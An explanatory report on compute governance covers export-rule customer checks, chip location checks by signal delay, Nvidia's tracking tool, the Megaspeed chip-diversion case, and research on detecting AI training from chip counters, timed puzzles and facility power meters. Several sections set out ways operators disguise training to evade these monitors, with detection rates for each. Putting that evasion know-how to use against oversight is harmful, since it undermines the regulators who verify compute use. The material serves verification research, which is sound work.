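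"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule covers clusters much smaller than those that train the largest models.

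The limit applies to the total that a data centre supplies to all such companies, and linked data centres count as one. An operator can be sure it is below the limit only if it knows the ultimate parent of every customer, however small. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

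In practice, this is a narrow know-your-customer (KYC) duty for anyone who rents out advanced American chips abroad. The provider has to check whether a customer is Chinese, but not whether the customer is training a dangerous model, so an American or European company could rent 100,000 chips without triggering the duty.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A contract shows where a data centre is supposed to be. To find out whether the chips are there, an overseer could start with a chip registry. Like a vehicle register, it lists every chip under a permanent identifier, and the owner records each sale or move. Ansari notes that one proposal for a global "pause button" on AI compute relies on such a registry. But an entry contains only what the owner reported, so somebody has to check it against the hardware.

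Inspectors can visit and read serial numbers. A cheaper method is to send the chip a message over the network and time the reply:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends a message, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. It is usually closer, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay.

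An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because nobody can speed up light in a fibre. For example, a chip in Beijing cannot answer a server in Singapore within a millisecond. The timing only locates the machine that replied, so the reply also needs a digital signature that no other machine can produce. With several servers in different places, the verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

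Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Tech Times article cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but perhaps not from the Malaysian side of the strait, and it is not enough to reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres. The method also does not show who is using the chip.

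### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia's stated aim is to help combat smuggling and diversion. The tool uses server readings and communication delays to assess whether chips are at an authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results in audits by BIS. Nvidia had reportedly already taken a smaller step in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens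 tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as five clusters of the 20,000-chip size that Amazon had announced by 2024. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not published the total number of its chips in use, so outsiders cannot work out what share this is. Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to, or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100 or H200. Tech Times adds that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

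A more basic difficulty is that someone who has diverted chips is unlikely to install tracking software on them. An overseer will notice the missing chips only by comparing the chips that report with a registry of all chips sold, so Fleet Intelligence would be much more useful alongside such a registry.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and lawmakers were still considering it at the end of the month. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. These differ greatly in strength, since a company that had lied about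 its chips could lie again in a signed statement. In the strictest version, a GPU would signal its location when it came online.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives acknowledged in technical discussions that they could of course meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked. Still, Nvidia is about to require location checks from its customers, so it can hardly regard them as impossible. The dispute now seems to be mainly about how much a determined smuggler could get past the checks. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, which would be checked before they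 could connect.

### What is known about diverted chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He also said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In a prepared statement, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

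The seller accepts that diversion happens, but nobody has publicly established how many chips are involved. Senators repeatedly asked how many had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the affair. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) calls the answers evasive. McGuire, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants investigators to examine the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out which data centres received the chips.

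The Megaspeed case, which McGuire recounts largely from reporting by The New York Times, is a good test of the customer checks described above. In October 2023, the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly incorporated Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then committed to be its main customer, and Megaspeed secured billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company.

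A check of Megaspeed's registration would have found nothing wrong, but looking into its beneficial owners and sources of money would have raised many questions. The size of its orders compared with its bank balance was itself a warning sign. It is up to investigators to determine whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese shell company and whether Nvidia knew.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Sellers can supply Aivres without a licence because the export rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia's refusal to sell therefore achieved little, because there was no shared record of the chips' successive owners.

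Location checks would have helped with only part of this. They could reveal that a chip sold to Singapore had moved to China, but not that engineers in China were remotely using a chip that had stayed in a Singapore data centre. To detect remote use, an overseer needs the customer records that the November rule now indirectly requires.

### Privacy, cost and trade

Cloud customers value confidentiality, especially AI companies with valuable secrets. Egan and Heim argue that KYC checks use only identities, orders and billing totals, so the provider never has to look at code or data. Most companies have already given their bank the same details about their owners. This is a fair answer for a company training a model the size of GPT-4, but it is less reassuring for a small firm that attracts suspicion because a director has ties to a country considered risky, which is one of the risk factors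 Egan and Heim list.

Another objection is cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect the burden for compute to be far lower, because only a handful of customers would cross their threshold and the providers are among the world's richest companies. That argument depends on a high threshold. The November rule starts at about 760 chips and also applies to smaller foreign operators, so its costs will probably fall on many more companies.

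Providers also worry about losing business. Customers who dislike the checks can move to a country without them, and foreign governments may hesitate to use a provider that reports to Washington. Heim and colleagues accept this and think the scheme will work only if many countries adopt it. Egan and Heim argue against a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers for the same reason. They think a ban would push China to build up its own industry and prevent the United States from seeing what those customers were doing.

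All of these schemes also ask companies to investigate the customers who pay them. McGuire thinks the Nvidia affair illustrates the risk of leaving export controls to private firms. Banking history supports this. US banks were legally required to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

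## Recognising training from the data centre's own readings

A customer list and a chip count show who could be training a large model, but not whether anyone is. An overseer can try to find out without looking at the customer's code, from readings that many data centres already take, such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. These readings differ between training and inference because the two jobs put different demands on the chips.

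### What training does to a chip

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step starts with a forward and a backward pass on a batch of data. When several chips share the job, they usually work on different data, so they have to exchange and combine their results. The optimiser, a part of the training program, then updates the weights.

Training affects a data centre's power, memory and traffic readings. The chips draw more power during the forward and backward passes than while they wait for each other, so power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. All the chips in a job go through the steps together, so their power also tends to rise and fall together. Memory use is higher than for inference on the same model, because the chips must store the intermediate results of the forward pass, the calculated changes and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. Traffic between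 the chips is heavy and regular, while very little goes to or from the internet. A public chatbot, by contrast, receives requests from outside all day in varying numbers.

Ordinary inference has no optimiser update, so the update is a good sign of training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* found the update particularly easy to recognise in a chip's power draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* counts a five-second stretch of readings as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step.

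A single snapshot is much less useful, because inference can load a chip in almost the same way as training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this on an Nvidia H100 with 286 set-ups that involved no training. They calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of operations the chip does per byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 set-ups (35%), the result was within the range for training. Language models came especially close while processing a prompt, because they handle all its tokens at once, much like the forward pass in training. They were easier to distinguish while writing an answer, because they do this one token at a time and the chip is limited mainly by the speed of its memory. A monitor therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

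### What each level of data reveals

The readings come from several levels of the data centre, and the more detailed ones reveal more about the customer's business. The table draws mainly on Heim and colleagues' account.

| Level | What it shows about the job | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most compute the job could have used, and whether the hardware suits large-scale training | The size of its AI work |
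| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether the job serves outside users, and whether computers elsewhere are taking part | How busy its service is, and when |
| Traffic between computers in the cluster | Which computers share a job, and how they divide it | The size of individual projects |
| Power drawn by each computer | How hard the hardware is working, and a rough estimate of compute | Its working pattern |
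| Standard chip counters | Whether the job is probably training | Roughly how much memory its models need |
| Detailed profiling counters | The approximate size of the model | Technical details it may consider a trade secret |

An overseer can start with the billing records and investigate further only if those records give reason to. Power readings need more care because power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. The provider therefore has to calibrate the estimate of that work for each type of machine.

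Heim and colleagues warn that some of these readings could expose details of a customer's data even if the provider never looks at the data. They want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it.

### A classifier built from nine counters

By 2022, researchers had built a classifier that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using readings from more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would carry over to a working data centre, because the researchers who produced them had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and no users were trying to hide anything.

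Rahman and Tajdari addressed the last two of these problems in June 2026. They recorded nine counters once a second:

- how busy the chip is
- how busy its memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processor
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent from the chip to the rest of the computer
- data received from the rest of the computer

They did this for 1,404 runs of about 150 different workloads on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining or an idle chip. Nearly half the training runs (421) were disguised.

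The classifier works on 30-second windows. For each window, a program turns the nine series of readings into 166 numbers, including averages, variation, growth in memory use, and how closely the power draw follows a repeating cycle. These numbers go into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts the window through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip is training.

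In the version meant for practical use, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. The second ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses only patterns in the readings. This makes it less dependent on particular chips, and an evader cannot escape detection simply by keeping power at a level typical of inference.

To test the method, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and repeatedly trained the classifier on four of them and tested it on the fifth. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows recorded during AI training (the recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (the false-positive rate). Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy, so a monitor could react quickly. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, was only 89.8% accurate, which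 suggests that combinations of readings matter more than any single one.

The classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depended on which chips it was trained on. In tests that left out each of nine GPU models in turn, it was 100% accurate on every omitted model except the B200, where it was at least 99.4% accurate. When it was trained on a single data-centre model, its accuracy on other data-centre models stayed above 90%. But a classifier trained only on a consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. A regulator therefore needs examples from several kinds of chip, preferably data-centre ones, but may not need new examples for every new Nvidia model.

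The experiments were far smaller than the jobs an overseer would most want to find. No run used more than eight GPUs in one computer, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, or five GPU-minutes each on average, while a frontier training run can last for months. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon. They also left out inference for many users at once, a large part of AI data centres' work, so the false-alarm rate there could be quite different.

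RL may be harder to classify than the ordinary training in these experiments. The model produces its attempts through inference, and some developers run this on separate chips from those that update the weights. A classifier could correctly label the chips producing attempts as running inference, even though their work is part of a training run and would count towards its compute under the rule Erben and colleagues propose.

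Better data would help with several of these gaps. A LessWrong post, *open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical*, suggests that publicly funded computing centres publish readings from their own AI jobs, labelled by type of job. It proposes starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips on which researchers are developing an open model called Apertus. AI companies have runs of this size but would probably not share the labels, and independent researchers, who would share them, lack the chips. The post acknowledges that volunteers are the operators nobody is worried about. Their data could still show how often a classifier raises false alarms at a real data centre.

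### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they designed new ways to make training look like something else, measured how well these worked, and then retrained the classifier with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise.

The most useful figure for an overseer is the detection rate for a disguise the classifier has never encountered. This rate was estimated by training the classifier on examples that excluded one family of disguises, then testing it on that family.

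| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected before the classifier had learned from any disguises | Detected when it had learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the job uses the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
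| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the work between chips | 72–100% | About 100% |
| 5 | Designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier that has learned only from honest jobs is unsafe to rely on, since it completely missed one of the disguises in the second round. Learning from some disguises helped it a great deal in detecting others. The average detection rate for a family of disguises it had not seen was 95.2% over the first four rounds and 92.2% over all five. The classifier detected a disguise every time once it had learned from examples of it.

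In the fifth and hardest round, the evader could examine the classifier from the round before, and some of its disguises escaped that classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises from the fifth round, the classifier detected an average of 87% of one unseen family of disguises and 43% of the other. The 43% family used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters and so leaves fainter traces. These are the "43 to 87%" figures usually quoted from the paper. They apply when a developer has obtained the regulator's classifier, so a regulator has good reason to keep it secret and update it often.

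The failures were all on single GPUs. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, even when it had not seen the method before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips, which the evader must also disguise. The result is encouraging, because large models need thousands of chips. But only four of the 20 families used several GPUs, and none was tested on more than one computer.

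Disguising training also requires more time or more chips. In one family of disguises, the chip stood idle for up to 95% of the run. At 95%, training takes 20 times as long, so the 29-day run to 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would last about 19 months. The classifier still detected 97.6% of this family on average when it had not been trained on it.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the contest favours the overseer in the long run because of energy use. An evader can spread out the energy that training's extra arithmetic uses but cannot avoid using it. This is true, but training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so inference on three times as many tokens would use about as much energy. The counters do not show how many tokens a model has processed, so total energy use is a much stronger clue if the overseer also knows how much work the model did for its users.

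### How many flags would be wrong?

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low, but training may be rare among the jobs a provider handles. Suppose that a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and that the classifier has the same error rates for whole jobs as for 30-second windows:

true alarms = 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

The provider gets about 402 flags, and only a quarter of them are correct. It misses about one training job.

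The paper reports a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 97.4%. That is much higher than in this example because training made up 62% of all runs in the experiment, compared with 1% here. The classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but the provider has far more permitted jobs for each training job, so a larger share of its flags are wrong.

Filtering the jobs by size first would help a lot. If the provider looked only at customers with enough chips for a large training run, it might be left with 200 jobs, 100 of them training. The same classifier would then give 99 true alarms and about three false ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why Heim and colleagues recommend excluding most jobs by size before classifying the rest. The filter would miss a large job that a customer had split between several providers.

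The overseer can also adjust the probability of training at which the classifier raises a flag. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed training runs. A cloud provider would probably choose a high threshold to avoid bothering its customers, while an inspector looking for one secret training run would choose a low one and accept the extra work.

A single flag should count for little, because a job lasts for many windows. An hour contains 120, so if errors were independent, a permitted job would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. Requiring flags in most windows would remove nearly all such random errors, but it would do little about a permitted job that resembles training the whole time.

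### What happens after a flag

A flag means a job looks like training, which is usually legal. In the example above, most of the 99 training jobs might come from small companies adapting an open-weight model to their own needs. The overseer still has to estimate how much compute a flagged job used and find out whether the customer had to report it.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask every customer with enough hardware for a frontier training run how it plans to use that hardware. The provider would then run the classifier on the customer's jobs and investigate if the result contradicts the customer's answer or is inconclusive. If the customer says, for example, that it trained several small models instead of one large one, the provider could ask for evidence, as a bank does with a suspicious payment, and limit the customer's access to chips in the meantime. Serious cases would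 go to the regulator. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator, because a false report could have serious consequences. A 3% rate does not really solve that problem, so a person should review each flag before anyone acts on it.

The provider could also take more detailed measurements of a flagged job, but this would slow the job considerably. Nvidia's profiling tool Nsight Compute collects a large set of measurements for each kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. According to *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of data processing on GPUs, it does this by running each kernel many times. sept-usc's *Wave*, the published code for a 2026 paper on overseeing AI models, uses Nsight Compute to check whether a model is larger or smaller than its operator has declared. Rahman and Tajdari put the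 overhead of this approach at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. Reading the nine standard counters causes no measurable delay.

Occasional use would cause less delay. Profiling a thousandth of a job would lengthen it by 1.2% to 5.3%, although in training a delay to one chip can hold up all the others. Nvidia also has a lighter tool, Nsight Systems, which records when each kernel and memory transfer takes place. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* found that it added very little to the running time.

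### When the operator controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, which is a much safer assumption when a cloud provider monitors a tenant than when an inspector monitors an owner. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical* points out that the operator controls the software that reports the counters, so a verifier cannot currently tell a real reading from a forged one or from a recording of an earlier job.

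Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining is a precedent for chips that recognise and restrict a particular kind of work on machines that other people own. In February 2021, Nvidia released a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3060, that was meant to recognise mining of the currency Ethereum and run it at about half speed. In March, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. Nvidia extended the limit to other cards in May 2021, but by May 2022 mining software could restore full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September. The limit therefore slowed some miners for a little over a year, even though they had a financial motive to defeat it and physical possession of the cards.

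Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that an owner's chips would need before a verifier could rely on the classifier. The chip must produce counter values that the owner cannot alter, sign them so that the owner cannot substitute other readings or replay old ones, and check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Current chips do not provide all of this.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, doubt that such protections would stop a well-resourced opponent. They note that researchers have repeatedly broken the secure areas built into Intel and AMD processors, and have broken the confidential-computing mode on Nvidia's chips at low cost. One alternative is an external meter. In a small check on one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that some disguises made the main processor work much harder, and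 that a cheap smart plug at the wall detected this extra work while the GPU's counters did not.

### Testing a chip with timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that would work even if both the computer and the GPU were under an opponent's control. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the reply on its own clock. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer, and the operator cannot hide this by altering the counters. They built four versions:

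| Test | What the GPU has to do | What slows it down | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one gives a result below a target | Other work on the chip's general-purpose cores and memory | Constant power use |
| Delay function | Square a very large number over and over, each time starting from the last result | Other work on the general-purpose cores | Constant power use |
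| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices | Work on the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | Constant, high power use |
| Memory test | Run a calculation on a large block of random data stored in the GPU's own memory | Moving the data elsewhere to make room for a model | Most of the GPU's memory |

The proof-of-work test relies on a simple relationship:

average time to solve a puzzle = 1 ÷ (attempts per second × chance of success per attempt)

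If another job takes half of the chip's capacity, the GPU makes half as many attempts per second and the average time to solve a puzzle doubles. Individual times vary widely by chance, so the verifier needs at least about 20 puzzles for a reliable average. The delay function's time is more predictable because the number of squarings is fixed and the GPU cannot do them in parallel.

The verifier can check the answer to the matrix puzzle without repeating the whole multiplication. If the GPU returns a matrix C as the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r in each round and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong answer has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one round, and at most a one-in-32 chance of passing all five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the five rounds take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than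 the multiplication.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100 GPU's memory and asked for a calculation on it at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. When they moved the data to the computer's main memory, the reply took more than 350 milliseconds longer. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model forced part of the block out of the GPU's memory and caused a visible delay. The test barely slowed other work and used almost no extra power, whereas the three continuous tests used noticeably more.

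However, 60 gigabytes is three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100, so the operator can't use most of the chip's memory for anything else. The memory test therefore suits chips that are supposed to be idle, for example under an agreement to pause training, better than chips in normal commercial use. The tests also can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so the verifier has to know how many the operator has.

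Monfared and colleagues do not give detection or false-alarm rates, and they leave the exact delay that should count as suspicious on each type of chip to later work. Their tests ran the language models only for inference. A late reply can show that a chip is doing other work, but the verifier would need another method to tell whether that work is training.

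## Recognising training with meters the operator does not control

An external meter clamps onto a power cable, so the operator cannot invent or replay its readings as it could with the chips' own counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a verifier could fit such meters to existing data centres and secure them against tampering.

The operator still controls everything behind the meter, including the choice and timing of jobs. External meters also require access to the building. Gargiulo and Kulp write in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

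### A fast probe or a slow meter

A verifier can put a fast probe on each chip or a slow meter on the cable that supplies a rack or a whole facility. A probe that takes millions of readings a second can distinguish the parts of a single training step, such as the optimiser update. A facility meter might take ten readings a second, and it measures the facility's total power, so it shows only that the steps repeat.

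Probes are a lot of work at scale, because each chip needs its own. If each probe took ten million two-byte readings a second, the probes on a cluster of 10,000 chips would together produce 200 gigabytes of data every second.

A facility meter is cruder, but the regular swings in power it measures are larger. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham trained a model on a single Nvidia A100, the chip drew about 370 watts, and its power varied by only a few watts (about 0.4%) from step to step. A single chip never has to wait for others, but published measurements suggest that a large job's power drops by about 30% while its chips exchange results.

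Utilities have recorded this rhythm at real sites. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyses readings that Dominion Energy, a US utility, takes 30 times a second from a 100-megawatt AI training load. The current rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds, or 0.4 hertz (Hz). The pattern could change completely every few days as the operator changed its training set-up. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that people at first mistook Dominion's 0.4 Hz rhythm for a stability problem in the grid.

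This is good evidence that the rhythm of training shows up on a meter outside the building. It does not test detection, because everyone already knew the site trained AI models and the operator was not trying to hide it.

### Measuring the current of one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the current through a cable, around the auxiliary power cables of one Nvidia H200. They took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

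The researchers made 930 ordinary recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran ten times in each of four modes: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and a form of training that processes several batches before each update. The other 250 recordings were of non-AI work, such as sorting and copying data, and of an idle chip.

Their workload classifier turns each recording into 30 numbers, which mostly describe how the signal divides between slow and fast variations. None depends on the absolute size of the current. The classifier then sorts the recordings in the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's. On models new to it, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

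The optimiser update shows up as a brief dip in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the speed of the chip's memory to limit this part of the step, so the arithmetic units do less work. Nearly all the useful information was in variations slower than 20,000 cycles a second. Keeping one reading in 256 lowered accuracy only to about 95%. At that rate, the 10,000 probes in the example above would produce less than one gigabyte a second.

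They then made 680 more recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates. The costs are ranges across four of the models, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning.

| Kind of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained only on ordinary jobs | Detected by a classifier trained on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
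|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the job down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Losing 28% of the speed makes a job take 1.4 times as long, and losing 69% makes it take 3.2 times as long. The 29-day run to 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would last between 40 and 94 days.

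Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect, as it was for the classifier that used chip counters. The update takes up only about 1% of the recording, so it hardly changes numbers calculated over all five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second check for the brief dip, which raised detection to between 98% and 100%. They set the check's sensitivity so that it caused no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back.

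This disguise also limits what the operator can achieve, because LoRA leaves most of the model unchanged and is better suited to adapting a finished model than to building a new one.

The results come from a single chip, and the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts. A working chatbot also writes answers, which loads a chip quite differently.

### Following the rhythm of a facility

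Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no recordings from a large data centre, because operators keep facility-scale measurements private, so they simulated the power consumption. Their model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) and draws on published measurements. It assumes that each training step lasts about a second, with high-power computing taking up 55% to 80% of that time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against measured power.

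Training is harder to recognise by its rhythm when that rhythm drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole job for seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of those with a typical drift of 0.4 Hz.

Their solution is a tracker that follows the rhythm as it moves, a method borrowed from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

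- It divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
- In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical level in that frame.
- It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each.

A path gains points for strong frequencies and loses points for jumping between them:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

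Strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio to the typical level, so a frequency at 2.7 times that level adds about one point to a path's score. Moving to the neighbouring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away, subtracts one point. A real rhythm is strong enough to outweigh these deductions as it drifts. Inference also varies a lot, but its strong frequencies are scattered, so a path loses many points moving between them. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard technique, finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all.

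The tracker reports training when the score passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would pass it. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. The tracker detected every training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift and 96% of runs with 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested.

### How good the meter has to be

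The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the readings were too far apart to follow a cycle that lasts about a second. Averaging each reading over a full second lowered detection to 32%, because the high and low parts of a step cancelled out. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling, as many do, would need about 3.4 readings a second.

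This is a modest requirement, but an operator's existing equipment may not meet it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The centre's monitoring system reads critical electrical equipment every three seconds at best. Dominion's grid sensors are much faster than necessary.

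Detection also depends on how much of the rhythm reaches the meter. If the power equipment between the chips and the meter removed 90% or more of the variation near 1 Hz, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%.

### Hiding from a facility meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested eight ways to disguise training, at 46 settings in total. These included moving the rhythm to another frequency within the search range, smoothing the change between the high and low parts of a step, and mixing the training with other jobs. The tracker detected training in at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. Irregular pauses hid training in at most 24% of windows, and training took 2.6 times as long at the setting that hid the most.

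The one serious weakness was uneven work, in which some steps process much more data than others. The two forms tested hid 55% and 73% of windows without slowing the chips. However, a model learns less from the same data when the work is uneven, so the operator needs more training to get an equally good model. In small experiments, the first form needed 267% more compute and the second 93% more, or 81% more with training settings adjusted to suit it.

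Those figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different. If the 93% increase also applied to a frontier model, the 29-day run would take 56 days. Needing 93% more compute would cancel out about four months of progress in training efficiency at the sixfold yearly gain mentioned earlier, or about a year of progress at the slower rate of just under a doubling each year. This would matter to a company racing its competitors, but a state with spare chips might accept it.

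Large training runs last for weeks, which gives the verifier many chances to detect them. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest facility would produce about three wrong flags a day. The researchers therefore combine the windows before raising an alarm. For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a weight:

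weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window that only 1% of training-free windows could match gets a weight of 5, while an average window gets about 0.7. The test multiplies the weights together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

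The combined test detected every run that used the first form of uneven work within six hours. It detected 44% of runs using the second form within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would detect few of the rest. Of the 200 simulated runs, 25 had a rhythm that left so little evidence that this test would not be expected to detect them at all.

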